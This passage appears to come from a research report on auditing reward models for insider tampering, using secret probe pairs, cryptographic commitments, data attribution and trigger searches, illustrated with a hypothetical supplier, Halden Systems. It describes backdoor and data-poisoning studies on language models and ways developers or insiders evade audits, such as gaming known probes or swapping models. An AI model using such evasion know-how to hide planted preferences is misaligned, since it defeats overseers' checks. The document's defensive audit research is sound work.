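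The reply is weaker if an insider needs only a small number of examples rather than a fixed share. The evidence conflicts. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* cites a 2025 experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to give a language model a simple backdoor, regardless of the model's size or the amount of other data. The 2023 study of reinforcement learning concluded that the share mattered more than the number. If 250 prompts were enough in a training run of a million, f would be 0.025%, and the auditor would need 12,000 random probes to be likely to get at least one hit. But the 250 documents taught a fixed response during pretraining, and a preference that the policy has to learn from scores may well take more examples.

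The auditor can also use large training logs to look for entities that nobody has put on a list. If the log contains several answers to each prompt, she can score them all with the baseline and the current model, have software group the answers by every name they mention, and see which names have gained in score. At the speed estimated earlier, scoring a million answers with two 8-billion-parameter models would take less than two days. If 1 answer in 10,000 mentioned Halden, the auditor would have about 100 such answers, which might be enough to detect a large shift even after correcting for thousands of names. This method is untested, and it would work poorly for a preference that depends on a condition the software doesn't group by.

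Some insiders need to alter only a narrow preference. A preference that affects one procurement decision, or one question in the week before an election, could greatly benefit the insider's principal and might take only a few dozen training answers to instill. Random probes would almost certainly miss it. To find it, the auditor would have to suspect that principal and write a question close enough to the affected one.

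## Keeping insiders from anticipating the probes

A probe about the right subject still fails if the insider expects it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on a similar problem in Japan, where regulators looked for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a tool for searching the company's advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements it found. This made Meta appear compliant, although it hadn't started checking advertisements systematically.

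### What an insider may learn

An auditor should assume that insiders know how probe audits work, because the method is public. She can only hope to keep the details of her own audit secret.

| What the insider knows | How this weakens the audit | What the auditor can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The public test suites | Good results on them are no evidence against tampering | Any secret pair |
| The topics | The insider knows which preferences nobody tests | New topics, and prompts from the training logs |
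| The exact pairs | Normal margins on those pairs reveal little about the rest of the topic | New pairs on the same topic |
| The timing | The audited model may differ from those in use between audits | Stored copies from other dates |
| Past results | They show what kind and size of change went unnoticed | New probe families and different alarm thresholds |

A leaked list of topics does more damage than leaked pairs when an insider wants to make a targeted change. If the pairs about Halden Systems leak, the auditor can write others. But if an insider learns that no probe mentions hospital suppliers, new pairs on the existing topics won't detect a change that affects only those suppliers.

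Nobody seems to have measured how much insiders gain from practising against an audit. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a January research note that describes itself as rough, raises the possibility that attackers who can practise this way have a very strong advantage, in which case "perhaps AI companies should silo some details about their audits". It proposes experiments in which attackers tamper with a model and practise against a defending team's fixed detection methods. If the attackers start to win, researchers can test whether keeping the methods secret restores the defenders' advantage.

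Forethought also suggests letting the defenders move last. In a probe audit, the developer would record the hash of the reward model before the auditor chose her probes. An insider who then learned the probes could not prepare that model for them, but could still use them to prepare the next one.

### Who writes and holds the probes

The people who write the probes should work outside the developer. If one person writes them all, one leak can expose the whole set. Suppose five writers produce the 50 families of 40 pairs from the earlier example. If each writes ten whole families, a leak by one of them exposes every pair in those ten. If two writers share each family, with 20 pairs apiece, a leak by one exposes the subjects of 20 families but only half of the pairs in each. Sharing families is better if the subjects are easy to guess anyway, as governments and large companies are, while assigning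 whole families is better if the list includes subjects that insiders wouldn't expect.

If each writer had a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 2% with one writer to about 10% with five. The auditor also needs someone to assemble the probe set, and that person normally sees everything. The writers could encrypt their pairs so that only the scoring machine can read them, but then nobody could check the set for duplicates or mistakes.

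Probes can also leak during scoring, because whoever runs the computer can record its inputs. The auditor should therefore score the pairs on an isolated copy of the reward model, in a secure environment of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose, and take away only the margins. Keeping the machine on the developer's premises, with both sides inspecting it beforehand and wiping it afterwards, makes the weights less likely to leak but takes more work.

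An auditor usually can't isolate an AI judge that the developer rents from another company. That company receives every pair, often many times because the judge has to be run repeatedly, and the developer may be able to see the account's records. The auditor should therefore treat these pairs as exposed after one audit.

Some developers may insist on doing the scoring themselves. Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for such cases. The developer first answers a large set of questions that both sides have agreed on. The auditor then looks up the answers to a secret selection of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading a database entry without revealing which one. The developer can't concentrate its false answers on the selected questions, so it has to falsify more answers overall. The auditor can catch it with a few questions to which she already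 has the true answers.

They tested the idea on classifiers that might treat two groups of people unequally. A company that knows the auditor's 400 questions, half about each group, can hide a one-point gap in approval rates by changing two answers. In a test with data on criminal defendants, hiding half of a racial gap took 39 false answers when the company knew the questions and 156 when it didn't. With 50 known answers, the calculated chance of catching the company rose from 68% to 90%. But in a test on hate speech, where the smaller group made up 8% of the data, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. A targeted change in a reward model, which affects very few pairs, is probably closer to the hate-speech case.

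The lookups are fast, taking about 28 milliseconds each on a 128-megabyte database. But if the developer is willing to hand over all the scores, the auditor doesn't need the cryptography, because she can keep secret which scores she plans to use.

Unannounced audits can give insiders less chance to prepare. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulators currently have to give companies notice of an audit. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing language-model services, the auditor poses as an ordinary user, reveals her identity only after the answers arrive, and then asks the company to prove that it computed them properly. For a reward model, it is simpler to have the developer store and hash every version used in training. The auditor can then choose which dates to examine later, when it is too late for the developer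 to prepare.

### Committing to the probes in advance

A developer that fails a secret audit may suspect that the auditor wrote the questions afterwards to fit her conclusion. The auditor can rule this out with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a message without revealing it. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning nobody can later pass off a different message as the original.

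A salted hash provides both. The auditor generates a salt, a long random string, for each probe pair and publishes

commitment = SHA-256(salt, pair)

Without the salt, an insider could guess a pair, compute its hash and look for a match. Guessing would be easy for matched pairs that all use one template. If the insider knew the template and the auditor's list had 200 names, 200 guesses would reveal which names she was testing. With a secret salt of 32 random bytes, an insider can't check even a correct guess.

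The audit then proceeds in this order:

1. The auditor publishes a salted hash of each pair, and another of her scoring rules and alarm thresholds.
2. The developer records the hash of the reward model.
3. The auditor scores the pairs.
4. If the developer disputes a result, the auditor gives the relevant pairs and salts to an arbitrator, who recomputes the hashes.

Hashing each pair separately lets the auditor reveal one without exposing the others, and it takes very little time or storage. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) reports committing to 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds, at 67 bytes each. The auditor must store the salts as carefully as the probes, because she can't prove what she committed to without the salts.

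### Reporting results and retiring pairs

Each result gives an insider some information. A single pass or fail conveys at most one bit per round, while a separate verdict for each of 50 families can convey up to 50 bits. The auditor can limit this information by reporting only a broad result, or by withholding the details until the model is no longer in use.

Both policies make an honest developer's work harder. If the auditor says only that "something about companies has changed", engineers may spend weeks looking for the change while the model being trained may keep learning the altered preference. It seems better to report evidence of tampering immediately and in full to a few people outside the team that builds the reward model, and to delay reporting the margins from an uneventful round.

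The auditor should retire a pair from the secret set once anyone outside the custody group may have seen it, even if nobody has misused it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, conclude that audits are unlikely to be secure if they use public test data, or reuse data that the company has largely learned. For AI tests in general, *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) calls for secret test sets, continual renewal of the tasks and scoring that outsiders can audit.

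Leaks may go unnoticed, so the auditor also needs a way to test for them. She can write 40 pairs about Halden at the same time, choose 20 at random to use now, and keep the other 20 sealed. A year later she scores both halves with the baseline and the current model. Suppose the margins have shifted towards Halden by 0.05 on average for the used pairs and by 0.60 for the sealed ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each half. The standard error of the difference is

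0.25 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.08

so the gap of 0.55 is about seven standard errors. The used pairs have probably found their way into the training data, by accident or on purpose.

This test doesn't need clean retrains. An honest retrain that happened to lean towards Halden would shift both halves by about the same amount, because the pairs were split between them at random. If the auditor had instead written the second half a year later, a change in her style could have produced the same gap.

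### Fixed and fresh probes

Auditors seem to face a choice between keeping the same probes and replacing them. Reusing probes lets them compare this year's results with last year's, but makes the probes more likely to leak. If they use new ones, a difference between the years could come from the probes rather than the model.

A stored baseline that still runs removes most of this difficulty. The auditor writes new pairs and scores them with the baseline, the current model, and the clean retrains. The pairs can be new to all of these models.

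If the developer has stored every version, she can even date a change with pairs that she wrote afterwards. Suppose she writes a new family about Halden in October and scores it with four versions of the reward model:

| Version | Average margin in favour of Halden |
|---|---|
| January (baseline) | 0.0 |
| April | +0.1 |
| July | +0.9 |
| October | +0.8 |

The preference appeared between April and July. She can now look through the update log for those three months, although nobody was testing for Halden at the time.

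A small fixed set of perhaps 100 pairs is still useful for tracking long-term trends. When an old version no longer runs, which often happens with rented AI judges, its past scores on this set are the only way to compare it with the new one. The set also saves the auditor from rescoring every old version to graph a trend. She should expect it to leak eventually, so a steady result on it should never be her only reason for clearing a model.

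The main work in using fresh probes is writing them. Matched pairs are quick to produce because a program can put new names and situations into templates, but near-ties take longer.

### Drawing topics at random

Suppose the auditor has a list of 1,000 possible topics and secretly draws 100 of them for each monthly round. An insider has altered the reward model's preferences on one topic. The chance that a given round includes it is 100/1,000, or 10%. Detection can't be more likely than that, because the auditor may draw the topic and still overlook the change. If she makes a new draw each month from the full list, the chance that at least one of 12 rounds includes the topic is

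1 − 0.9^12 = 0.72

If her probes detect the change in 80% of the rounds that include the topic, the chance of detection is 8% per round and 63% over the year's 12 rounds (1 − 0.92^12 ≈ 0.63).

These figures assume that the altered model stays in use all year. A reward model may do its damage during a much shorter training run, which includes fewer rounds.

| Monthly rounds while the altered model is in use | Chance that the topic comes up |
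|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 12 | 72% |

A three-week training run might even fall entirely between two rounds. Stored versions help with this too, because the auditor can include last spring's reward model in each later round. This brings the chance back up to 72% over 12 rounds. By then, though, the policy will have learned the preference, so the developer will have to retrain or withdraw it.

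Drawing topics independently each round prevents an insider from using past topics to predict future ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the auditor will cover the whole list. She could cover it in ten rounds by never repeating a topic, but an insider who learned which topics she had used would then know which ones wouldn't come up again for months.

It may be better to test every topic than to sample. With 40 pairs per topic, the full list of 1,000 topics would require 80,000 scores per model, which would take less than two hours at the speed estimated earlier for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. An auditor with an isolated copy can score every topic in every round, provided that she corrects for the larger number of tests. Drawing 100 topics makes sense if each use exposes the pairs, as with a rented judge, or if she can't afford to write pairs for the whole list. Neither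 approach will detect an altered preference on a topic that isn't on the list, or one that depends on an arbitrary trigger that none of the probes contain.

### What the theory can guarantee

Researchers have asked whether clever questions could prevent a company from cheating an audit altogether. Most of this work concerns classifiers that approve or refuse applicants, and the property under audit is usually the gap in approval rates between two groups. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, considered a company that passes the audit and then switches to another model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its conclusion would stay accurate after any such switch:

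|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h that the company could switch to

Here μ(h) is the real gap under model h, μ̂ is the auditor's estimate, and ε is the error she accepts. The guarantee holds only if the auditor knows what class of model the company uses, such as simple linear models, and the new model gives the same answers as the old one to every question she asked.

Random questions can give an accurate estimate without giving this guarantee. In Yan and Zhang's example, the auditor asks about a random half of one group. Her estimate is accurate when she makes it, but if the company's models are flexible enough, the company can later change its answers for the other half and move the gap by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang describe a method that chooses the best possible questions but would require an impractical amount of computation, and a more practical version that nearly matches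 it.

The guarantee becomes very weak for flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a company's models can produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions does better than random sampling. The range of gaps that remains possible after the audit is

2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor asked about. The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, so the range is 2 before she asks anything. Asking about 10% of each group narrows it only to 1.8. To narrow it to 0.1, she would have to ask about 95% of both groups.

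In experiments with three small datasets, Godinot and colleagues (2024) found that more flexible models generally left more room for manipulation. For most types of model, a company could choose a version that was hard to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy. On the two larger datasets, however, the most accurate versions were mostly easy to audit. Godinot and colleagues concluded that regulators need more than the ability to send a model questions and read its answers.

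More questions do help somewhat. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company with unlimited flexibility could widen the gap after an audit of B questions. The increase is at least

(N − B)/s

where N is the number of people whose answers the company would like to change and s is the size of the larger group. Take two groups of 500, with half of each approved. The company would like to approve the 250 refused applicants in one group and refuse the 250 approved in the other, so N is 500. Even if the auditor spends 100 questions on exactly those people, the company can still open a gap of (500 − 100)/500, or 80 percentage points. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, real classifiers fell short of this worst case, but larger audits still reduced the manipulation without eliminating it.

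A modern reward model has billions of weights and is presumably closer to the flexible extreme than to a linear model, so an auditor shouldn't expect a manipulation-proof guarantee from probes alone. But much of the danger in these theorems comes from switching models after the audit, which a recorded hash would expose. The theorems also allow for any change, while a real insider wants to favour somebody. Probes based on guesses about the likely principals can therefore still do much better than random sampling, though without a guarantee.

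A company can also give false answers during the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied an auditor who uses her knowledge of the task to check whether the answers look plausible. They proved that if the company has the same knowledge, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor needs a private set of examples with known correct answers to have a chance of catching the company. But even then, if her examples show no gap between groups, the company's corrected answers will never look suspicious.

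In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. With up to 5,000 questions, the amount a company could hide fell to zero in only one of the four plotted cases, the easy task of recognising a smile.

This result means that secret probes are of limited use when the developer reports the scores. The auditor compares scores against the declared baseline, but the developer also has that baseline and can work out the expected score for any pair it receives. The probes therefore have to be both secret and scored independently, on a model that the auditor has confirmed is the one in use.

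### Disputed results, compromised auditors and senior staff

A secret test is hard to contest. The developer can't check whether a flipped pair contained a factual error, and outside researchers can't repeat the audit. Salted hashes allow an arbitrator to examine the disputed pairs, but they don't show whether the rest of the set is good. Karamuk and colleagues suggest revealing a random sample of the pairs. The auditor commits to every pair and registers the commitments with several independent servers. A random number from a public network, which issues a new one every three seconds, then determines which pairs she has to reveal. She can't pick a favorable sample as long as the network is sound and at least one of the required servers is honest.

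If the auditor has to open 10% of the pairs, the chance of revealing at least one of 50 bad ones is over 99%, but the chance of revealing a single bad pair is only 10%. The check can therefore expose careless work but is unlikely to expose one rigged question. It also has to stop her from registering several versions and showing only the best. With 1,000 pairs, ten of them bad, she would escape 35% of the time with one attempt and 88% with five hidden ones. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have each server accept only one registration under an agreed name. A drawback for the auditor is that she has to retire every pair she opens to the developer or the public.

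Once the auditor retires a set of pairs, she can publish it with its salts so that anyone with access to the old reward models can repeat her work.

Some probes may need no secret before the audit. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a public audit set that anyone can reproduce. The parties first fix the model, the evaluation rules and the program that generates the questions. An unpredictable public number then determines which questions the program produces. For matched pairs, the number could select the names and situations. Nobody could leak the selection in advance because nobody, including the auditor, would know it. But the developer would know the program and its full list of names, so an insider could still see which subjects the program would never produce. A public draw would therefore suit the well-known principals, and the auditor could reserve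 the secret set for the less obvious ones.

Auditors can also leak probes or ignore results, whether because of bribery, threats or hacked computers. A government that wants a loyal model has the means to try all three. Splitting the authorship of the probes limits how many one person can leak, and the sealed pairs may reveal a leak. A developer or regulator can also hire a second auditor with her own probes. If both auditors independently draw 100 of the 1,000 topics, the chance that at least one of them tests the altered topic rises from 10% to 19% per round. A second auditor also makes it harder for either one to bury a finding, but roughly doubles the cost.

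The hardest case is a senior executive who wants the model altered, because the executive may choose the auditor, negotiate her contract, decide when she gets access and ask to see her draft report. The board or a regulator can take over these decisions, appoint her for a fixed term and receive her results at the same time as management. The developer can also deposit each reward model with an outside custodian during training, so that the auditor doesn't have to ask the executive for it later. Encrypting the deposit and dividing the key among several parties reduces the risk of theft. But secret probes won't catch an executive who has engineers deposit one model and train with another, so the auditor still has to check the deposit against the training logs.

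## Investigating a difference and reporting the result

A flagged family shows that the current reward model treats some subject differently from the baseline, and the auditor has to find out why. She first asks the developer to preserve the current model, the training data, the logs and the code, because whoever made the change may try to remove the traces. She asks for everything, since asking only for material about Halden Systems would reveal what she has found. She then starts with checks that take minutes and leaves retraining, which may take days, until last.

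Suppose a developer declares its baseline in January and updates the reward model in July. In the next audit, margins in the Halden family have moved by an average of 0.8 towards answers that praise the company. No family moved by more than 0.33 in any of 19 clean retrains. However, the auditor ran these retrains without July's new data because the developer had not yet handed it over, so they show ordinary variation but not the effect of the update.

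### The order of investigation

| Step | Result in the Halden case | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the scoring | The margins agree to within 0.01 | A passing fault, such as a damaged file |
| Check the template and software | The shift remains with the declared template and code | A cause outside the weights |
| Read the update log | One new data source, no mention of Halden | A declared change to this preference |
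| Write new pairs | Praise of Halden gains 0.7, praise of Marlow gains nothing | A quirk of the first 40 pairs, or a general taste for praise |
| Retrain from the declared data | The retrains favour Halden too | An edit to the finished weights as the main cause |

Repeating the scoring catches only intermittent faults. If the auditor uses the wrong template both times, she gets the same wrong margins. With an AI judge, the repeat also corrects for chance variation in the verdicts. She picked the family because its shift looked extreme, so new verdicts will usually show a smaller one.

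To check the template and software, she restores the declared version of each component, one at a time. If the shift disappears when she restores the declared scoring code, someone has changed the code, and its edit history should show when. A wrong template would usually change the results on the anchor pairs too, but those look normal here.

An entry in the update log explains a shift only if it listed that shift in advance as an expected effect. July's entry records 20,000 new preference pairs about business decisions from an outside contractor, with "more detailed advice" as the expected effect. That is too vague to cover favouritism towards one supplier. Even a specific entry would show only that somebody approved the change, which could still be improper.

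New pairs give a fairer estimate of the shift, because the auditor didn't select them for looking extreme. They also show whether the model is responding to the company or to something else. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as preferences for the styles of particular language models. A preference for one writer's style can look like favouritism, so both answers in each new pair should again come from the same writer.

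*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a good test for such explanations. The auditor adds the suspected feature to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, adding the feature raises the lower score and removing it reduces the higher one. When GPT-4o proposed explanations for the choices of three reward models, only 35% to 38% passed both halves of the test. A model trained on the results of such tests still reached only 48% at best. An auditor therefore shouldn't trust a plausible explanation, including her own, until she has tested it.

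An auditor could also measure the strength of a preference by writing pairs as He and colleagues do, leaving the better answer unchanged and rewriting the worse one to include the suspect feature. If the current model now prefers the worse answer because it praises Halden, the preference is strong enough to outweigh the difference in quality.

An auditor who runs out of explanations for a difference can use a language model to suggest more. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

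She should also test related subjects, such as Halden's products and its parent company. When OpenAI investigated its models' habit of mentioning goblins, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Retraining comes last because it takes the most compute. The auditor trains three reward models on all the declared data and three more without July's new source. The first group favours Halden by 0.7 on average and the second by 0.0, so the new source caused the preference. If neither group had favoured Halden, the declared data and recipe would be unlikely to have produced the developer's model, and the auditor would look for edited weights, undeclared data or altered training code.

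### Tracing the preference to training examples

In this case, a simple text search finds 240 pairs about Halden among the 20,000. If the responsible examples never mention the company, the search will miss them, and the auditor needs data attribution, which ranks training examples by how much they probably contributed to a behaviour.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B, a language model whose makers released its training data. The model refused harmful requests before direct preference optimisation on 378,341 preference pairs, but afterwards it sometimes complied if the request came with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

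The "probe" in their title is a direction inside the network and has nothing to do with probe pairs. They collected 150 prompts that set off the fault and fed a compliant answer and a refusal to the model as it was before preference training. For each answer they averaged the network's internal activations at one layer, then subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's. The mean of these 150 differences is the vector v. For each training pair, they computed a vector d in the same way, as the accepted answer's activations minus the rejected answer's. They then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity:

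score = (v · d)/(‖v‖ × ‖d‖)

The score is 1 if a pair pushes the model in exactly the direction of the fault and −1 if it pushes the opposite way. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. To test whether these pairs caused the fault, the researchers changed the 30,000 highest-ranked ones and retrained the model.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers, top-ranked pairs changed | Harmful answers, random pairs changed |
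|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 7.63% |
| Removed | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Labels swapped | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Swapping the labels on the ranked pairs cut the behaviour by 78%. But swapping the labels on random pairs cut it by 35%, so part of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, whereas removing pairs did no measurable harm.

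Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $500 for having a language model rate every answer's toxicity. The toxicity ratings worked better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. Their error margins cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. That variation may be considerable, since removing 12,000 random pairs led to 8.18% harmful answers, more than removing none. Xiao and Aranguri tested one behaviour in one family of models, and they say nobody has tried the method on reinforcement learning from human feedback. An auditor could adapt it to a reward model by taking v from her own probe pairs, but this is also untested.

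The answers in the OLMo data came from 20 language models. With the best ranking method, dropping every pair that involved the four most suspect models cut the behaviour by about 85%. However, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the web version of the study from Aranguri's company, Goodfire, notes that each ranking method picked a different four. A ranking can evidently help repair a model without being reliable enough to justify blaming a supplier of data.

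Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, worked on reward models directly. An influence function estimates how the penalty on a small set of trusted pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence of pair i = −∇L(trusted pairs)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(pair i)

∇ is the gradient, which measures how a penalty responds to small changes in the model's weights. L is the penalty on the trusted pairs, ℓ is the penalty on the training pair, and H describes the curvature of the training penalty. A positive result means the training pair made the reward model worse on the trusted set.

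Researchers reversed labels in a dataset of 15,000 pairs, changing 6.56% of them to favour long answers or 4.17% to favour flattering ones. The method scored 0.80 at finding the pairs that favoured length and 0.71 for flattery, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, so a flagged probe family would be about the right size to serve as the trusted pairs, with the baseline's preferences taken as correct. But the score for length fell to 0.62 when the trusted pairs came from a different dataset, so probes that look unlike the training data may work poorly.

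Min and colleagues also applied the method to a public Anthropic dataset without reversing any labels. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspect pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. As far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with that dataset. An auditor who finds many wrong labels at the top of such a ranking has therefore found a likely cause of the difference, but can't conclude from those labels alone that someone tampered with the data.

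### Searching for an unknown trigger

Data attribution is impossible if the insider has deleted the training data. *ToxScreen*, from July 2026, tests what an investigator can do with only a model's weights and a suspicion about the kind of misbehaviour. It covers about 800 language models with planted backdoors, built on six models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, but no reward models.

Only one of its four search methods, token look-up, recovered triggers. Token look-up inserts one candidate token at a time into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the misbehaviour follows. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The other three methods use gradients to construct inputs that cause the misbehaviour. They produced generic jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave although nobody planted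 them.

The test conditions were easier than those of a real investigation. The pool contained about 24,000 random tokens plus the actual trigger, and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real investigator wouldn't know that position, and her pool might not contain the trigger.

The study gives no overall false-alarm rate, but the rate was clearly high for some models. On one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the median harmless token set off the misbehaviour 53% of the time. On a Qwen3 4B model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Clean models matched to the safety classifiers showed no comparable outlier, which suggests that comparison with a clean model would help.

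Another test measures how much a candidate trigger weakens the connection between the model's weights and the behaviour under study. It removed most of the false candidates while keeping nearly all the real triggers. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in its method section but uses 0.80 in its results, so the test needs to be tried on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

A stored baseline helps an auditor because she can ignore any token that changes both reward models' scores equally. Inserting each of 24,000 tokens into 40 probe pairs would require 1.92 million scores per model, or about a day and a half at the speed estimated earlier for 8 billion parameters. This search would miss triggers longer than one token.

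A search through tokens would also miss a preference without a trigger word. In one of the attacks, models turned negative in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed Elon Musk, depending on the model. A probe family about the right person could find such a preference, and probes about a related person may sometimes be enough. A Llama model trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

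### A biased source or deliberate tampering

The auditor knows that the contractor's 20,000 pairs made the reward model favour Halden. The contractor may have drawn its questions from a forum for Halden's customers, or someone may have altered the labels. These checks help to tell the two apart:

| Check | Biased source | Tampering after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the developer's file with the contractor's original | The files match | 180 of the 240 labels about Halden differ |
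| Have independent people judge the pairs again | They disagree about as often on Halden as on other subjects | They reject most of the Halden labels |
| Test other companies in the same source | Some have gained too | Only Halden has gained |
| Read the access records | An ordinary import | One account edited the file after the quality check |

Suppose the results match the right-hand column. The auditor trains three more reward models with the contractor's original labels, and the preference for Halden disappears. She has shown that the edits caused the preference. If the files had matched, she would still have had to ask whether someone at the contractor had tampered with the labels before delivery.

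The reward model's behaviour could not have settled this, because training uses the pairs and their labels, not the reasons behind the labels. If honest labellers had made the same 240 choices, the same recipe and seed would have produced an identical reward model, with the same margin on every probe.

*Alignment Tampering* shows how a reward model can learn to favour a word that its labeller doesn't favour. The researchers trained a policy to write good answers that contained the word "AI" and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then labelled pairs of these answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But because the better answers tended to contain the word, it appeared only in the chosen answer in 41.21% of the pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. The resulting reward model preferred the answer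 with "AI" in 76.9% of matched pairs. Policies trained in the same way to promote Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike did so more often after selection by such a reward model.

The researchers built this link between quality and bias on purpose, and they say it is an open question whether it arises naturally. A preference for Halden might come from a contractor whose best writers happened to know Halden's products. An insider could also produce the same preference by altering the policy that writes the answers, and every label would still stand up to review. The paper's detector for such policies had a false-positive rate of 56%, so an auditor can't use it to tell which happened.

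Finding the edited labels does not establish a motive. A faulty script could have reversed them, although it would be odd for that to affect only one company. Someone could also have made the edits from a stolen account. Establishing intent requires messages and interviews, and an auditor usually lacks the power to question staff.

### Wording the verdict

A statement that an auditor "found no tampering" is of little use unless readers know what she could have found. The report of a pass should list the families tested, the smallest shift she would probably have detected, the baseline, and the gaps in coverage.

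She can work out the smallest detectable shift from her clean retrains. Suppose a family's mean shift varies between retrains with a standard deviation of 0.10, and she raises an alarm at 0.40. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a true shift of 0.40 sets off the alarm only half the time. For a 90% chance, the shift has to be

0.40 + 1.28 × 0.10 = 0.53

A shift of that size would nearly triple the policy's odds of writing the favoured answer if β were 0.5, as in the earlier idealised example. Averaging can also mask a strong preference that affects only a few pairs. If 4 of the 40 pairs shift by 2.0 and the rest don't change, the family's mean moves by 0.2, and the alarm goes off about 2% of the time.

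A pass might read as follows:

> Within the limits below, we found no unexplained change between the reward model in use on 1 October 2026 and the copy that the developer declared on 12 January. We confirmed from the training logs that the October model supplied the rewards we sampled. We scored 2,000 secret pairs in 50 families, covering 15 governments, 20 companies and 15 public figures. No family's average margin moved by more than 0.27. If every pair in a family had moved by 0.53, we would have had a 90% chance of detecting it. We did not test other subjects, other reward signals, or preferences that depend on a trigger absent from our pairs. Our comparison also cannot reveal a preference that the January copy already had.

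Because a full list of families would help insiders, the auditor can publish only the broad groups and give the list to the board or a regulator.

A failure needs the same details, and it should keep what she measured apart from what she infers:

> The reward model introduced in July 2026 favours answers that praise Halden Systems. Compared with the January baseline, the average margin moved towards the company by 0.8 on 40 secret pairs and by 0.7 on 60 new ones. In 19 clean retrains, no family moved by more than 0.33. This change is not listed in the update log. It recurred in three retrains on the developer's data but in none of three that used the contractor's original labels. In the developer's file, 180 of those labels are reversed. We conclude that these reversals caused the preference. We have not established who made them or why, or how much the preference has affected the policy.

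If the investigation doesn't find the cause of a difference, the auditor should report the difference as unexplained. Reporting a pass would hide the evidence, and the evidence isn't enough to report tampering.

### False alarms and halting a training run

If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer that audits every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Each false alarm can take up weeks of engineers' time, expose secret probes and put innocent staff under suspicion. After several, people may stop taking alarms seriously.

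Most alarms may be false even when the audit works well. Suppose insiders tamper with 10 of every 1,000 updates, and the audit catches 8 of them but also raises about 50 false alarms on the other 990. Then only 8 of the 58 alarms, or 14%, are real. This is reason enough not to accuse anyone before the later steps, but a 14% chance of tampering is too high to ignore while a policy is learning from the model.

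Pausing for three days while the auditor investigates is certain to lose three days of training. If training continues, there is a 14% chance of having to discard those three days of work, so the expected loss is about ten hours. By this estimate, it is better to save a copy of the policy and keep training.

The calculation fails if anyone uses the policy's answers in the meantime, because going back to an old copy of the policy doesn't undo what it has passed on to other models. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause of the goblin habit, and a later search found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in that model's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress it.

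Switching to the stored baseline is often the best compromise. The policy keeps learning from preferences the developer has already declared and loses only the benefits of the latest update. Leaving out prompts about Halden would be easier but less safe, since the altered model would still score all other answers and the auditor may not have found everything the preference affects.

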